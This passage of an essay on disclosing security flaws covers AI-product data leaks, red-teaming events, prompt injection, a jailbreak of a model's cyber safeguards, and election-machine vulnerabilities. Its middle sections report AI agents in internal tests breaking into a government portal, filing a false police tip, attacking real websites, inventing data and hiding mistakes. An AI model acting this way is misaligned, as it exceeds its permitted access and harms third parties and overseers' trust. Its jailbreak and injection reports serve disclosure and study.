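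Rabbit then hired a security firm to attack its systems and announced that its protections were "working as intended". The firm hadn't tested the vault that stored users' login tokens, because the vault belonged to another company and Rabbit couldn't authorize an attack on it.

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz checked DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz sells protection against such mistakes, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the find, but DeepSeek's users still benefited.

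Ian Carroll and Sam Curry became curious about McDonald's hiring chatbot, Olivia, after reading complaints on Reddit that it gave nonsensical answers. As they recount in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they applied for a job and tried to manipulate the bot, but it seemed to have only a set list of replies. They then guessed the password to an old test account belonging to its maker, Paradox.ai. From there, another fault let them open other people's conversations with Olivia. Paradox.ai had published no security contact, so they emailed people there more or less at random. They first reported the problem on the evening of 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and the company had fixed the rest by the next evening.

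Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. The figure seems to come from the numbering of the chat records, which had reached about 64 million. Paradox.ai replied in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records contained no personal information. The researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which included names and contact details. Seven is far too few to show what most of the records contained, but checking more would have meant reading more strangers' job applications.

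Paradox.ai admitted that its own penetration tests had missed the fault, and it promised a bug bounty. It also stressed that nobody else had used the forgotten account. Krebs on Security (2025) then searched collections of stolen passwords and found that malware had taken a Paradox.ai administrator's logins in June 2025, so the company's password problems went beyond one old account.

In January 2026, a neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker asked him whether two talking toys she had ordered for her children were safe. The toys, made by Bondu, use large language models to chat with children aged three to nine. Thacker's friend Joel Margolis found in about half an hour that Bondu's internal console let in anyone with a Google account. Thacker (2026) writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that he and Margolis could see children's names and birth dates, and the transcript of every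 conversation children had with the toy. There were more than 50,000 transcripts, according to a letter to the company from the US senator Margaret Hassan (2026).

Margolis emailed Bondu's support team and then found its chief executive on LinkedIn. Ten minutes after he sent the full report, the console was offline. Bondu's engineers had fixed the other faults by the next day, one of them after working until six in the morning. Bondu responded well, but Thacker had also learned that the whole team shared customer support, so all of them had access to the children's data, and blocking outsiders didn't change that. Hassan asked how many employees could see the data, since the company had promised to limit access strictly to those who needed it.

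Bondu, Paradox.ai and Rabbit each checked their own records and said that outsiders had done no further damage. The companies may well be right, but nobody without access to the logs can confirm it. Hassan asked Bondu to explain how it knew.

A software fault can also reveal whether a product is what people think it is. Moltbook became popular in early 2026 as a social network where AI agents talked to one another. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that an open database contained 1.5 million access tokens for agents but only about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of nearly 90 tokens per owner, so there were far fewer people behind the agents than the number of agents might suggest.

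### Partial repairs

*Gender Shades*, the audit that preceded NIST's work on bias in face recognition, is still one of the best records of what happens after outsiders publicly report a fault in how a product behaves. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified people in photographs as male or female. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

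The study came out in early 2018. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 21% to under 2%, Megvii's from 35% to 4% and IBM's from 35% to 17%. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

This roughly compares publicised faults with unpublicised ones, and it suggests that naming the companies made a difference. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they may have been improving too. The three named companies also knew which test they would face again, so their products may have improved more on that test than in shops or police stations.

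People still disputed whether anyone should use these products after their accuracy improved. In June 2020, during protests against police violence in the United States, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face-recognition software and Amazon suspended police use of its own.

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found a fault in ChatGPT that ordinary testing would probably have missed. A certain kind of request made the chatbot stop responding in its usual manner and copy out text from its training data, including real people's contact details. This happened about 150 times as often as in normal use. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

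OpenAI then made the request less likely to work, but the researchers pointed out that this did not remove the weakness, because the model had still memorised the text. Somebody else could find another way to extract it. OpenAI would have needed to train a new model to be sure that the passages were gone.

Companies have the same difficulty with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model will read. Models don't reliably distinguish the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow. In 2025 the firm Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

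There is no general fix for prompt injection so far. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude that works inside a web browser in August 2025, new safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November, on a different test with a newer model, the share was about 1%, which the company said was still a meaningful risk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December that developers might never completely prevent prompt injection.

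Understandably, companies' bounties treat behavioural faults differently. OpenAI pays for reports of some harmful actions by its agents, but its safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic (2025) ran an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks against its strictest safeguards. A company that paid anyone for any jailbreak might have to keep paying for variations on a fault it couldn't fully repair.

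### The crowd at DEF CON

The public test at DEF CON in 2023 used a large crowd instead of a small team to look for behavioural faults. Its 2,244 participants had more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, whose names the organisers concealed. Kennedy Mays, a student from Georgia, got one of them to say that 9 plus 10 is 21. She first got it to treat the sum as a private joke, and after a few more messages it repeated the answer without mentioning the joke.

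The organisers' report, published in 2024, found that many successful attempts looked much like ordinary use. When a participant asked a model to write a story or play a role, or claimed to be an expert, the model would often accept a false statement. An honest user who has a fact wrong might get the same agreement. The report didn't identify which company's model had failed at what, so customers couldn't use it to choose between the models.

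In August 2024 DEF CON's AI Village, which hosts such tests, changed its approach and invited visitors to examine a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models openly. The 495 people who took part had to show that the model did not behave as described in its documentation. Each report needed a set of tests that demonstrated a pattern of such behavior, not just one strange answer. A panel that included institute staff judged the reports, paid for the good ones and decided whether to correct the documentation.

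The 2024 event was much smaller than the 2023 one, and the institute had less to hide than a company with a secret product. But it addressed two complaints about the 2023 event by letting participants choose what to look for and requiring someone responsible for the model to answer them.

Sven Cattell, the AI Village's founder, was nevertheless scathing about public red teaming in a review of that year's conference. He argued that testers could not do the job properly while developers failed to document what their models were supposed to do. He wanted AI testers to have something like the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. His complaint is fair. Testers can identify a wrong maths answer without documentation, but they cannot report that a chatbot gives too much medical advice unless its developer has said how much it should give.

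Later events recruited different participants and tested different systems. In late 2024 Singapore's government brought together more than 50 experts from nine Asian countries to test four models, in English and in their own languages, for cultural stereotypes that participants at the Las Vegas event would probably not recognise. In spring 2025 the company Gray Swan AI ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute to attack 22 AI agents that had tools and simulated private data. Participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules, for example by handing over data or making a forbidden payment.

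About 3.3% of those attempts worked. If each attempt had a 3.3% chance of working and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.967^100). The organisers found that most agents could be broken within 10 to 100 tries. An attacker can keep going until something works, so a low success rate is poor protection unless the operator notices the failed attempts.

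### How many trials are enough?

Testers who find no fault can't tell whether it is absent or only rare. If a fault occurs in 1% of uses, the chance that 300 independent, randomly chosen trials all look fine is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Someone who sees no failures in 300 such trials can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but can't say much more. As a rough rule, the highest plausible rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

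Now suppose the fault occurs once in 100,000 uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, a tester needs a number of trials, *n*, large enough for 0.99999^*n* to fall to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,572,

or roughly 300,000. With 300 trials the chance of seeing it is only 0.3%. But if people use the product ten million times a day, the fault turns up about 100 times every day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in ten million uses |
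|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

Running 300,000 trials by hand, at a minute each, would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A program can send the questions much faster, though so many odd requests may get the tester's account closed. Somebody then has to find the bad answers. If a second program screens them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms along with perhaps three real failures.

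Even the 2023 DEF CON crowd was small by this standard. Its 17,000 conversations covered 21 tasks and eight models, so an even spread would have given about 100 conversations to each pairing of task and model. If none of those 100 showed a failure, a true failure rate of 3% would still be quite plausible. The judges accepted about half the submissions, but that share isn't a failure rate, because participants chose what to submit and were trying to make the models fail.

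Repairs are also hard to check. Suppose a company says that a new version gives a certain kind of bad answer 1% of the time, down from 2%. An outsider would need about 2,300 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, and the company may withdraw the old version before those trials are finished.

These calculations assume that testers draw their questions at random from ordinary use. Good testers don't, because real faults tend to cluster. If a chatbot always fails in a dialect used in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample will probably miss the problem, but a speaker of the dialect will find it on the first try. *Gender Shades* used this approach. The products it tested looked accurate on average, and the researchers found the fault because they had deliberately collected enough pictures of the people it affected.

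Knowing where to look can save an outsider hundreds of thousands of trials, which is a strong reason to have many different kinds of tester. But it doesn't show how often the fault occurs across all users. Measuring that would require analyzing users' conversations, which only the company has.

### Models that outsiders never meet

Outsiders can open an account on a released product, but companies also run unreleased models, and versions without the usual safeguards, for their own research. Even vetted customers in trusted-access programs, which unlock some abilities that the public doesn't get, can't observe a company's internal tests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in such tests had interfered with other people's computer systems.

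One of these cases is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of correspondence about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

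OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, in a review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". They emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken too long, ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

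OpenAI sent its email to the address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, which hadn't noticed the break-in itself, read the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the delay.

Coordinated disclosure would have given Services Australia time to repair the flaw. Instead, the agency had no chance to fix it during the 83 days, and anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

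The delay in Philadelphia was nearly as long. On 18 July, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police website about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form to say it might have information, leaving the name and contact fields empty. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, which described seeing "someone matching the description in the area".

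Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam and taken no further. They told the Associated Press, whose report ran in Fortune as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". This tip did no visible harm, but a more convincing one might have sent a detective to somebody's door.

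Outsiders can't tell from the 81 days how long Anthropic knew about the tip before it called the police. Unless a company publishes both the date it found an incident and the date it reported it, outsiders can't tell whether it found the incident late, which is a monitoring problem, or found it early and waited, which is a disclosure problem.

Both incidents belong to a longer series. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six had occurred during training or evaluation, and they included invented data and attempts to hide mistakes (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). A month later, Forlini (2026) reported four more cases in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI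 had rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Anthropic's trouble started with cybersecurity exercises in which a testing partner set the targets. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers use. These models, too, were running without the released products' protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that Anthropic eventually searched that many transcripts and found that four models had reached the open internet.

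The models' instructions seem to explain much of this behaviour, since the exercise called for attacking a pretend company. But when Anthropic's researchers tested that explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. The company also said that its models stuck to their exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they did. It released the transcript of the edited experiment for others to study, which is more than most companies offer, but outsiders have to take its word about the hundreds of millions of transcripts it searched.

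OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing facts that no user could have discovered. Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A company that discloses no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for any. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalise the ones that search hardest.

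An outside investigator who relies on a company's cooperation can see only what the company agrees to show. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, critics complained that OpenAI had limited the scope of the investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) called for a regulator that could investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

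The traces an AI agent leaves in the records of somebody else's website give outsiders one source of evidence that doesn't depend on the companies. The false tip, for example, sat in the police site's spam folder for almost three months. Website operators could look for such traces themselves, though they would have to recognise an AI model's message among the other spam.

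## Does publishing flaws do harm? Election trust and AI misuse

Critics of publishing flaws worry that it teaches attackers how to exploit them. In elections, they also worry that someone who wants to claim falsely that an election was stolen can point to a real laboratory demonstration and leave out that there is no sign anyone used the flaw.

Defenders of publication usually reply that secrecy leaves the flaw in place for the next person who finds it. This argument is persuasive when a maker has ignored private reports, as L0pht complained in 1998, but less so when a repair is a few days away or when no complete repair exists, as with many faults in AI models.

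### Mojave Research in Puerto Rico

In spring 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, asked a small cybersecurity firm to examine a Dominion voting system used in Puerto Rico's 2024 elections. The firm, Mojave Research, already did other technical work for ODNI but had never tested election equipment. Officials asked it to copy the system's contents without the vendor's oversight, according to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work*. Reuters linked the operation to allegations that Venezuela had hacked the island's voting systems. Director Tulsi Gabbard's office denied that Venezuela was the reason and said the work concerned technical vulnerabilities. The inquiry produced no clear evidence of Venezuelan interference.

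Mojave's team spent about six weeks on the analysis in the basement of its chief executive, Jason Wareham. They found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in the system's commercial software and successfully exploited five. None of the vulnerabilities was new, and all had fixes, some available well before the election. The team also found reused passwords, disabled firewalls, badly implemented cryptography, and active cellular modems that opened a way into software people had thought was isolated.

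The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses or altered votes, but that doesn't prove nobody did. Wareham called the report preliminary and said the firm had wanted another six months to a year to search the data. Mojave had also examined only one system from one manufacturer, so it suspected but had not shown that other makers have similar problems.

Mojave gave ODNI a report of about 100 pages in July 2025. Wareham said officials then asked the firm to expand its team from about 10 people to 60. Manbir Gulati, the firm's chief technology officer, said officials also provided money for more voting equipment to test before the 2026 midterm elections. But in October, during a government shutdown, Mojave received a stop-work order.

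ODNI has said the contract ended because Mojave had completed its analysis of the voting machines. Wareham believes it ended partly because he refused to say that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. He blames a group he calls "White House-adjacent", particularly Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who advised Trump on election matters. According to Wareham, an ODNI official told him that Olsen had accused the firm of taking money from the liberal billionaire George Soros. In September Wareham sent ODNI a sworn declaration and financial records to refute this. Lyngaas reports in *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine* that CNN reviewed the declaration and the email about the stop-work order.

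These documents confirm that the dispute took place, but not what caused the contract to end. Wareham lost business, so he has an interest in his version, and he admits he has no direct proof that the White House ordered the firm's removal. Still, ODNI's explanation doesn't account for the planned expansion, and it would be odd to order a firm to stop work it had already finished. Reuters separately reported that Olsen had argued for ending Mojave's work. Neither Olsen nor ODNI answered Defense One's questions.

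Wareham and Gulati publicly described their findings at DEF CON's Voting Village in August 2026, 13 months after submitting the report. Researchers usually give a manufacturer 90 days before publishing, less than a quarter of that time. Repairs had still made little progress. Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business in 2025, said it had never received the report. Gulati said Liberty had told the researchers it planned no changes before November, and he expected the machines to be in much the same condition for that month's election.

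Mojave had worked as a contractor, so its client decided who could read the report. An outside tester with the same findings could have told Dominion in July 2025 and published that autumn, a year before the midterms. Secrecy therefore caused the delay. The talk probably helped attackers little, since the 12 vulnerabilities were already public. Attackers could learn from it that a particular system had not been repaired, which is useful, but a good attacker would have tried old flaws first anyway.

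Election researchers were more worried about how political campaigners would use the findings. Some feared that people would use the real weaknesses to support unfounded claims of manipulation, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026). Gulati had considered the same risk before taking the job, but decided that election security was still worth investigating, whatever the officials' motives.

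### Flaws that officials kept for themselves

Keeping a flaw secret doesn't always keep it from people who might misuse it. A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report back so that the appointees could pass the findings to the White House. ProPublica's *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine* (2026) attributes this account to two former officials. CISA's staff were also instructed not to tell the manufacturer about any flaws, although the agency would normally have done so.

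One of the former officials feared that the White House would keep the findings "in their back pocket" and use them to invalidate results it disliked. CISA's staff kept saying the request was impossible, partly because the people who could have done it had just lost their jobs in the administration's cuts. The appointees eventually stopped asking, so no test took place.

Buying a machine secretly can be sensible, because the manufacturer may specially prepare one that a tester orders openly. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for hiding the flaws from the only company that could fix them. But ProPublica's sources are anonymous, and they described what they feared about the appointees' motives, not what they saw.

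If a tester publishes a voting-machine flaw in May, officials have six months before a November election to install a fix, plan extra checks of the paper ballots and explain the problem to voters. If a politician first reveals the same flaw the morning after the election, officials can't do any of this in time, and the losing side has good reason to suspect that someone used the flaw to change the result. Keeping flaws secret could therefore damage trust more than publishing them early, even if nobody used one to change a vote.

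For months, White House officials also held back an ODNI report on significant vulnerabilities in the nation's voting machines, according to three people cited in Reuters' *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near*. Some officials worried that the report would lower Republican voters' confidence, while others objected that it didn't do enough to support Trump's false claims about 2020, according to The Standing's *Reuters exclusive reveals White House suppressed ODNI voting machine vulnerability report* (2026). Election officials who rely on federal findings to plan software updates and other checks had to prepare without it, as IBTimes UK's *White House Leaves Voting Machine Report Unpublished Before US Midterm Elections* reported.

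People who make false claims don't necessarily need a published flaw. In 2025 Olsen looked for a way to ban voting machines used in more than half of the states, and Reuters' *Trump officials tried to ban half of U.S. voting machines* reports that he and others cited conspiracy theories. In July 2026 Trump gave a televised address about newly declassified intelligence that he said showed Chinese interference in the 2020 election. The intelligence showed that China had obtained personal information on about 220 million voters, but not that it had changed any votes or could manipulate voting systems. If researchers had published nothing for twenty years, people would probably still have made these claims using other material, though perhaps with less effect on undecided people.

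### What the news does to voters

The best available experiment on this kind of news tested reports of attacks rather than flaws. In *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned participants to watch invented but realistic news reports about cyberattacks on election systems, reports about attacks on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or a neutral report.

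Reports of attacks lowered trust in the election among supporters of both parties. The drop was largest among people whose candidate had lost, and two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the results. Many of them could have moved only slightly, since this figure doesn't measure the size of the change. Even the reports about the power grid lowered trust in elections.

Belief that the count was accurate fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post. Shandler and colleagues think the machine voters found the threat more personal. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to voting methods, and those who choose to vote by post may differ in other ways.

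The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary disclosure, because news that hackers have attacked an election is much more alarming than news that a researcher has found a weakness. But participants saw the news only once, whereas a real story can run for weeks with politicians commenting on it.

Dutch surveys offer evidence from a real disclosure of flaws. According to Duenas-Cid, 84% of voters expressed high trust in voting machines in the 2006 parliamentary election study. In the 2010 study, after the campaign against Nedap's machines and the return to paper, 69% did. This fall of 15 percentage points isn't a clean measure of the campaign's effect, because many other things happened in those four years. The 2006 election also took place seven weeks after the hackers appeared on television, so the 84% may already reflect some of their influence.

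Even in 2010, 47% of Dutch voters preferred machines and only 24% preferred paper. When asked which was more trustworthy, 27% chose machines and 22% chose paper. One of Duenas-Cid's interviewees recalled that the machines were never a big issue for the general public. The Dutch party system may have helped, because almost every serious party wins some seats and few voters feel robbed of an election. An American presidential race has one winner, so the same disclosure might do more damage there.

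It also matters whether the loss of trust is a mistake. The hackers were right about the Dutch machines, so voters had good reason to trust the machines less. Publication does harm when it makes people doubt something sound, such as a hand count of paper ballots, or wrongly believe that somebody has used a flaw. By this standard, Dutch voters seem to have reacted too little. Duenas-Cid also worries about underreaction, since people will keep using an insecure system if it feels secure.

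False claims of voter fraud reduce trust in elections. In a national survey experiment after the 2018 midterms, *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* found that exposure to such claims lowered confidence in the integrity of elections, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but didn't lower support for democracy itself. MIT Election Lab (2023) reviewed research and concluded that confidence in elections seems easier to damage than to strengthen.

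Some damage is preventable, though perhaps not for long:

- UC San Diego researchers showed people an official video about election security before the 2024 election. It raised trust, even when a video of Trump alleging fraud followed it, but the effect had disappeared a week later.
- *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested warnings about election rumours, written by a language model, on 4,293 registered voters. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week and raised confidence among supporters of both parties.
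- Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, asked 2,000 Americans about different kinds of post-election audit. Who ran an audit and how they ran it mattered much more for confidence than what it found, unless it found exceptionally large errors.

The audit result is encouraging for people who publish flaws, because it suggests that voters can tolerate hearing about some errors if they trust the people checking. Reassuring voters without checking is riskier. Research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?* found that election officials can raise trust by telling people that voting machines aren't connected to the internet. But officials in Puerto Rico would have had trouble defending that statement after Mojave found active modems in the system.

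None of these experiments tested how voters react to a researcher's report of a flaw, which is what a tester deciding whether to publish would most like to know. A useful experiment would show some voters only the finding and show others the finding with two added sentences, one saying there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw and one explaining how paper ballots would reveal a wrong count. If the added sentences prevented most of the loss of trust, the better response would be to include this context in reports rather than publish fewer of them.

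### Fable, Mythos and a safeguard with a hole

The main fear with AI models is that publishing a flaw will help attackers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check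 its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. The company argued that the weakness was narrow and that withdrawing models over similar weaknesses would stop practically every new release in the industry. At launch, it had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

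Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restriction. Alex Stamos organised it (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The signatories included people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban*, 2026). They wrote that taking the best tools away from defenders without good reason was "dangerous" while adversaries were advancing quickly.

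Most of the signatories hadn't read Amazon's findings, but Katie Moussouris had, because Anthropic had privately shown her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the disputed behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that trying to remove it would make the model worse at protecting software. She compared the order to a 2013 international agreement that controlled "intrusion software". That agreement, which she had spent years helping to renegotiate, was worded so broadly that it also covered people reporting vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. Axios reported that the administration responded by portraying her as a "radical Democrat".

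The government had some reason for its position. Three days after the release of a powerful new model, officials had evidence of a flaw in its safeguards and couldn't immediately know how big the flaw was. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos could do, waiting two weeks for a full analysis might have been a serious mistake. The order makes less sense if other models could already do the same things, because an attacker could use one of those.

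Anthropic tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples weren't dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique, because strong and weak models can perform alike on an easy task. A harder target might have shown a difference. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

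The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model.

Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that routine programming is what defenders do all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Her complaint is hard to dismiss, because the classifier has the same base-rate problem as face recognition in a station. If one programming request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about 100 honest requests for each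 attacker it stops. Attackers and honest programmers can both switch to another model, but many more honest programmers will be inconvenienced.

She goes further and argues that the danger lies in the bugs, not in the models that find them. This is too simple, because a bug that only a few experts could find becomes more dangerous when anyone with an account can use a model to find it, at least until someone fixes it. Her argument works best when maintainers fix flaws promptly, which many can't do.

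The June dispute doesn't fit neatly with either side of the argument about disclosure. Amazon's researchers kept their method private, but their finding still had enormous consequences, and the secrecy made the government's decision harder to check. Full publication would have let other experts test the claim, but also given the technique to anyone who wanted it before Anthropic had a fix.

Anthropic has proposed a compromise in which companies and governments would use a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily somebody could discover it. A researcher could then publish a jailbreak's score without revealing the method. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has opened a channel for outside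 researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable. The scores would be more convincing if somebody other than the affected company assigned them.

### More reports than repairs

AI models can also produce flaw reports in bulk, as Google found before it suspended its open-source bounty. Counts of recorded flaws and the attacks that follow can mislead people about whether publication is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and that attackers use 1% of each year's flaws. The number used would double from 500 to 1,000, although the share stayed the same.

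The number of recorded flaws with a known attack rose from 500 in the first year to 1,000 in the second, because the total grew while the share attacked held steady at 1%. This weakens the argument that publication is safe because 99% of recorded flaws lead to no known attack. The 1% is also a minimum, since it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in December.

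It is also unclear from the share whether publication caused the attacks. Attackers may have been using some of those 1,000 flaws before anyone reported them, in which case publication warned the victims. They may have learned of others from the published reports, as the people who wrote Code Red and Nimda evidently did. Researchers would need the dates of each flaw's first attack, publication and repair to tell these cases apart. They would also need some idea of how many people each attack hurt, since one flaw in a hospital system could matter more than a thousand in programs that hardly anyone uses.

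Counts of repaired flaws can also mislead. If a public list contains 10,000 reported flaws and only 500 are marked as fixed, some of the rest may be recent reports, false alarms or flaws that somebody fixed without updating the list. The list also can't show whether a public deadline would have made maintainers work faster, unless flaws that had a deadline are compared with flaws that didn't.

A deadline works on a company that has engineers but would rather assign them to other work. It doesn't help a maintainer who has too few people to make the repairs. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small program might be able to fix two flaws a week. If she receives 100 reports on one day, each with a 90-day deadline, she will have fixed about 26 when the deadline arrives, and the other 74 will become public unfixed. If attackers would bother to use only one of the 100 flaws, and she can't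 tell which, the chance that it is among those 74 is about three in four.

She would gain more from a reliable ranking, or from reports that come with a tested repair, than from more secrecy or more pressure. In July 2026 the White House launched a federal clearinghouse that is supposed to check reported flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and decide which to repair first. Moussouris responded under the headline "All that Glitters is Not Patched".

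## Anti-circumvention law and its exemptions for research

A tester who reports a flaw carefully and harms nobody may still have broken the law in finding it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the main American anti-circumvention law, has worried security researchers for a quarter of a century. Congress passed it in 1998 to protect films, music and software from digital piracy. But the software in a voting machine is copyrighted too, so the law also applies to people who open one up to see how it counts votes.

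### A law against bypassing locks

Section 1201 forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work, or avoiding, removing or disabling its protection, without the copyright owner's authority. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), a measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a user has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get access to the work. A password easily fits this definition because the user has to enter information to open the program.

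Under anti-circumvention law, a digital lock can count as "effective" even if it is easy to break. In 2000 a federal judge in New York rejected the argument that the encryption on DVDs didn't qualify because people had broken it so easily.

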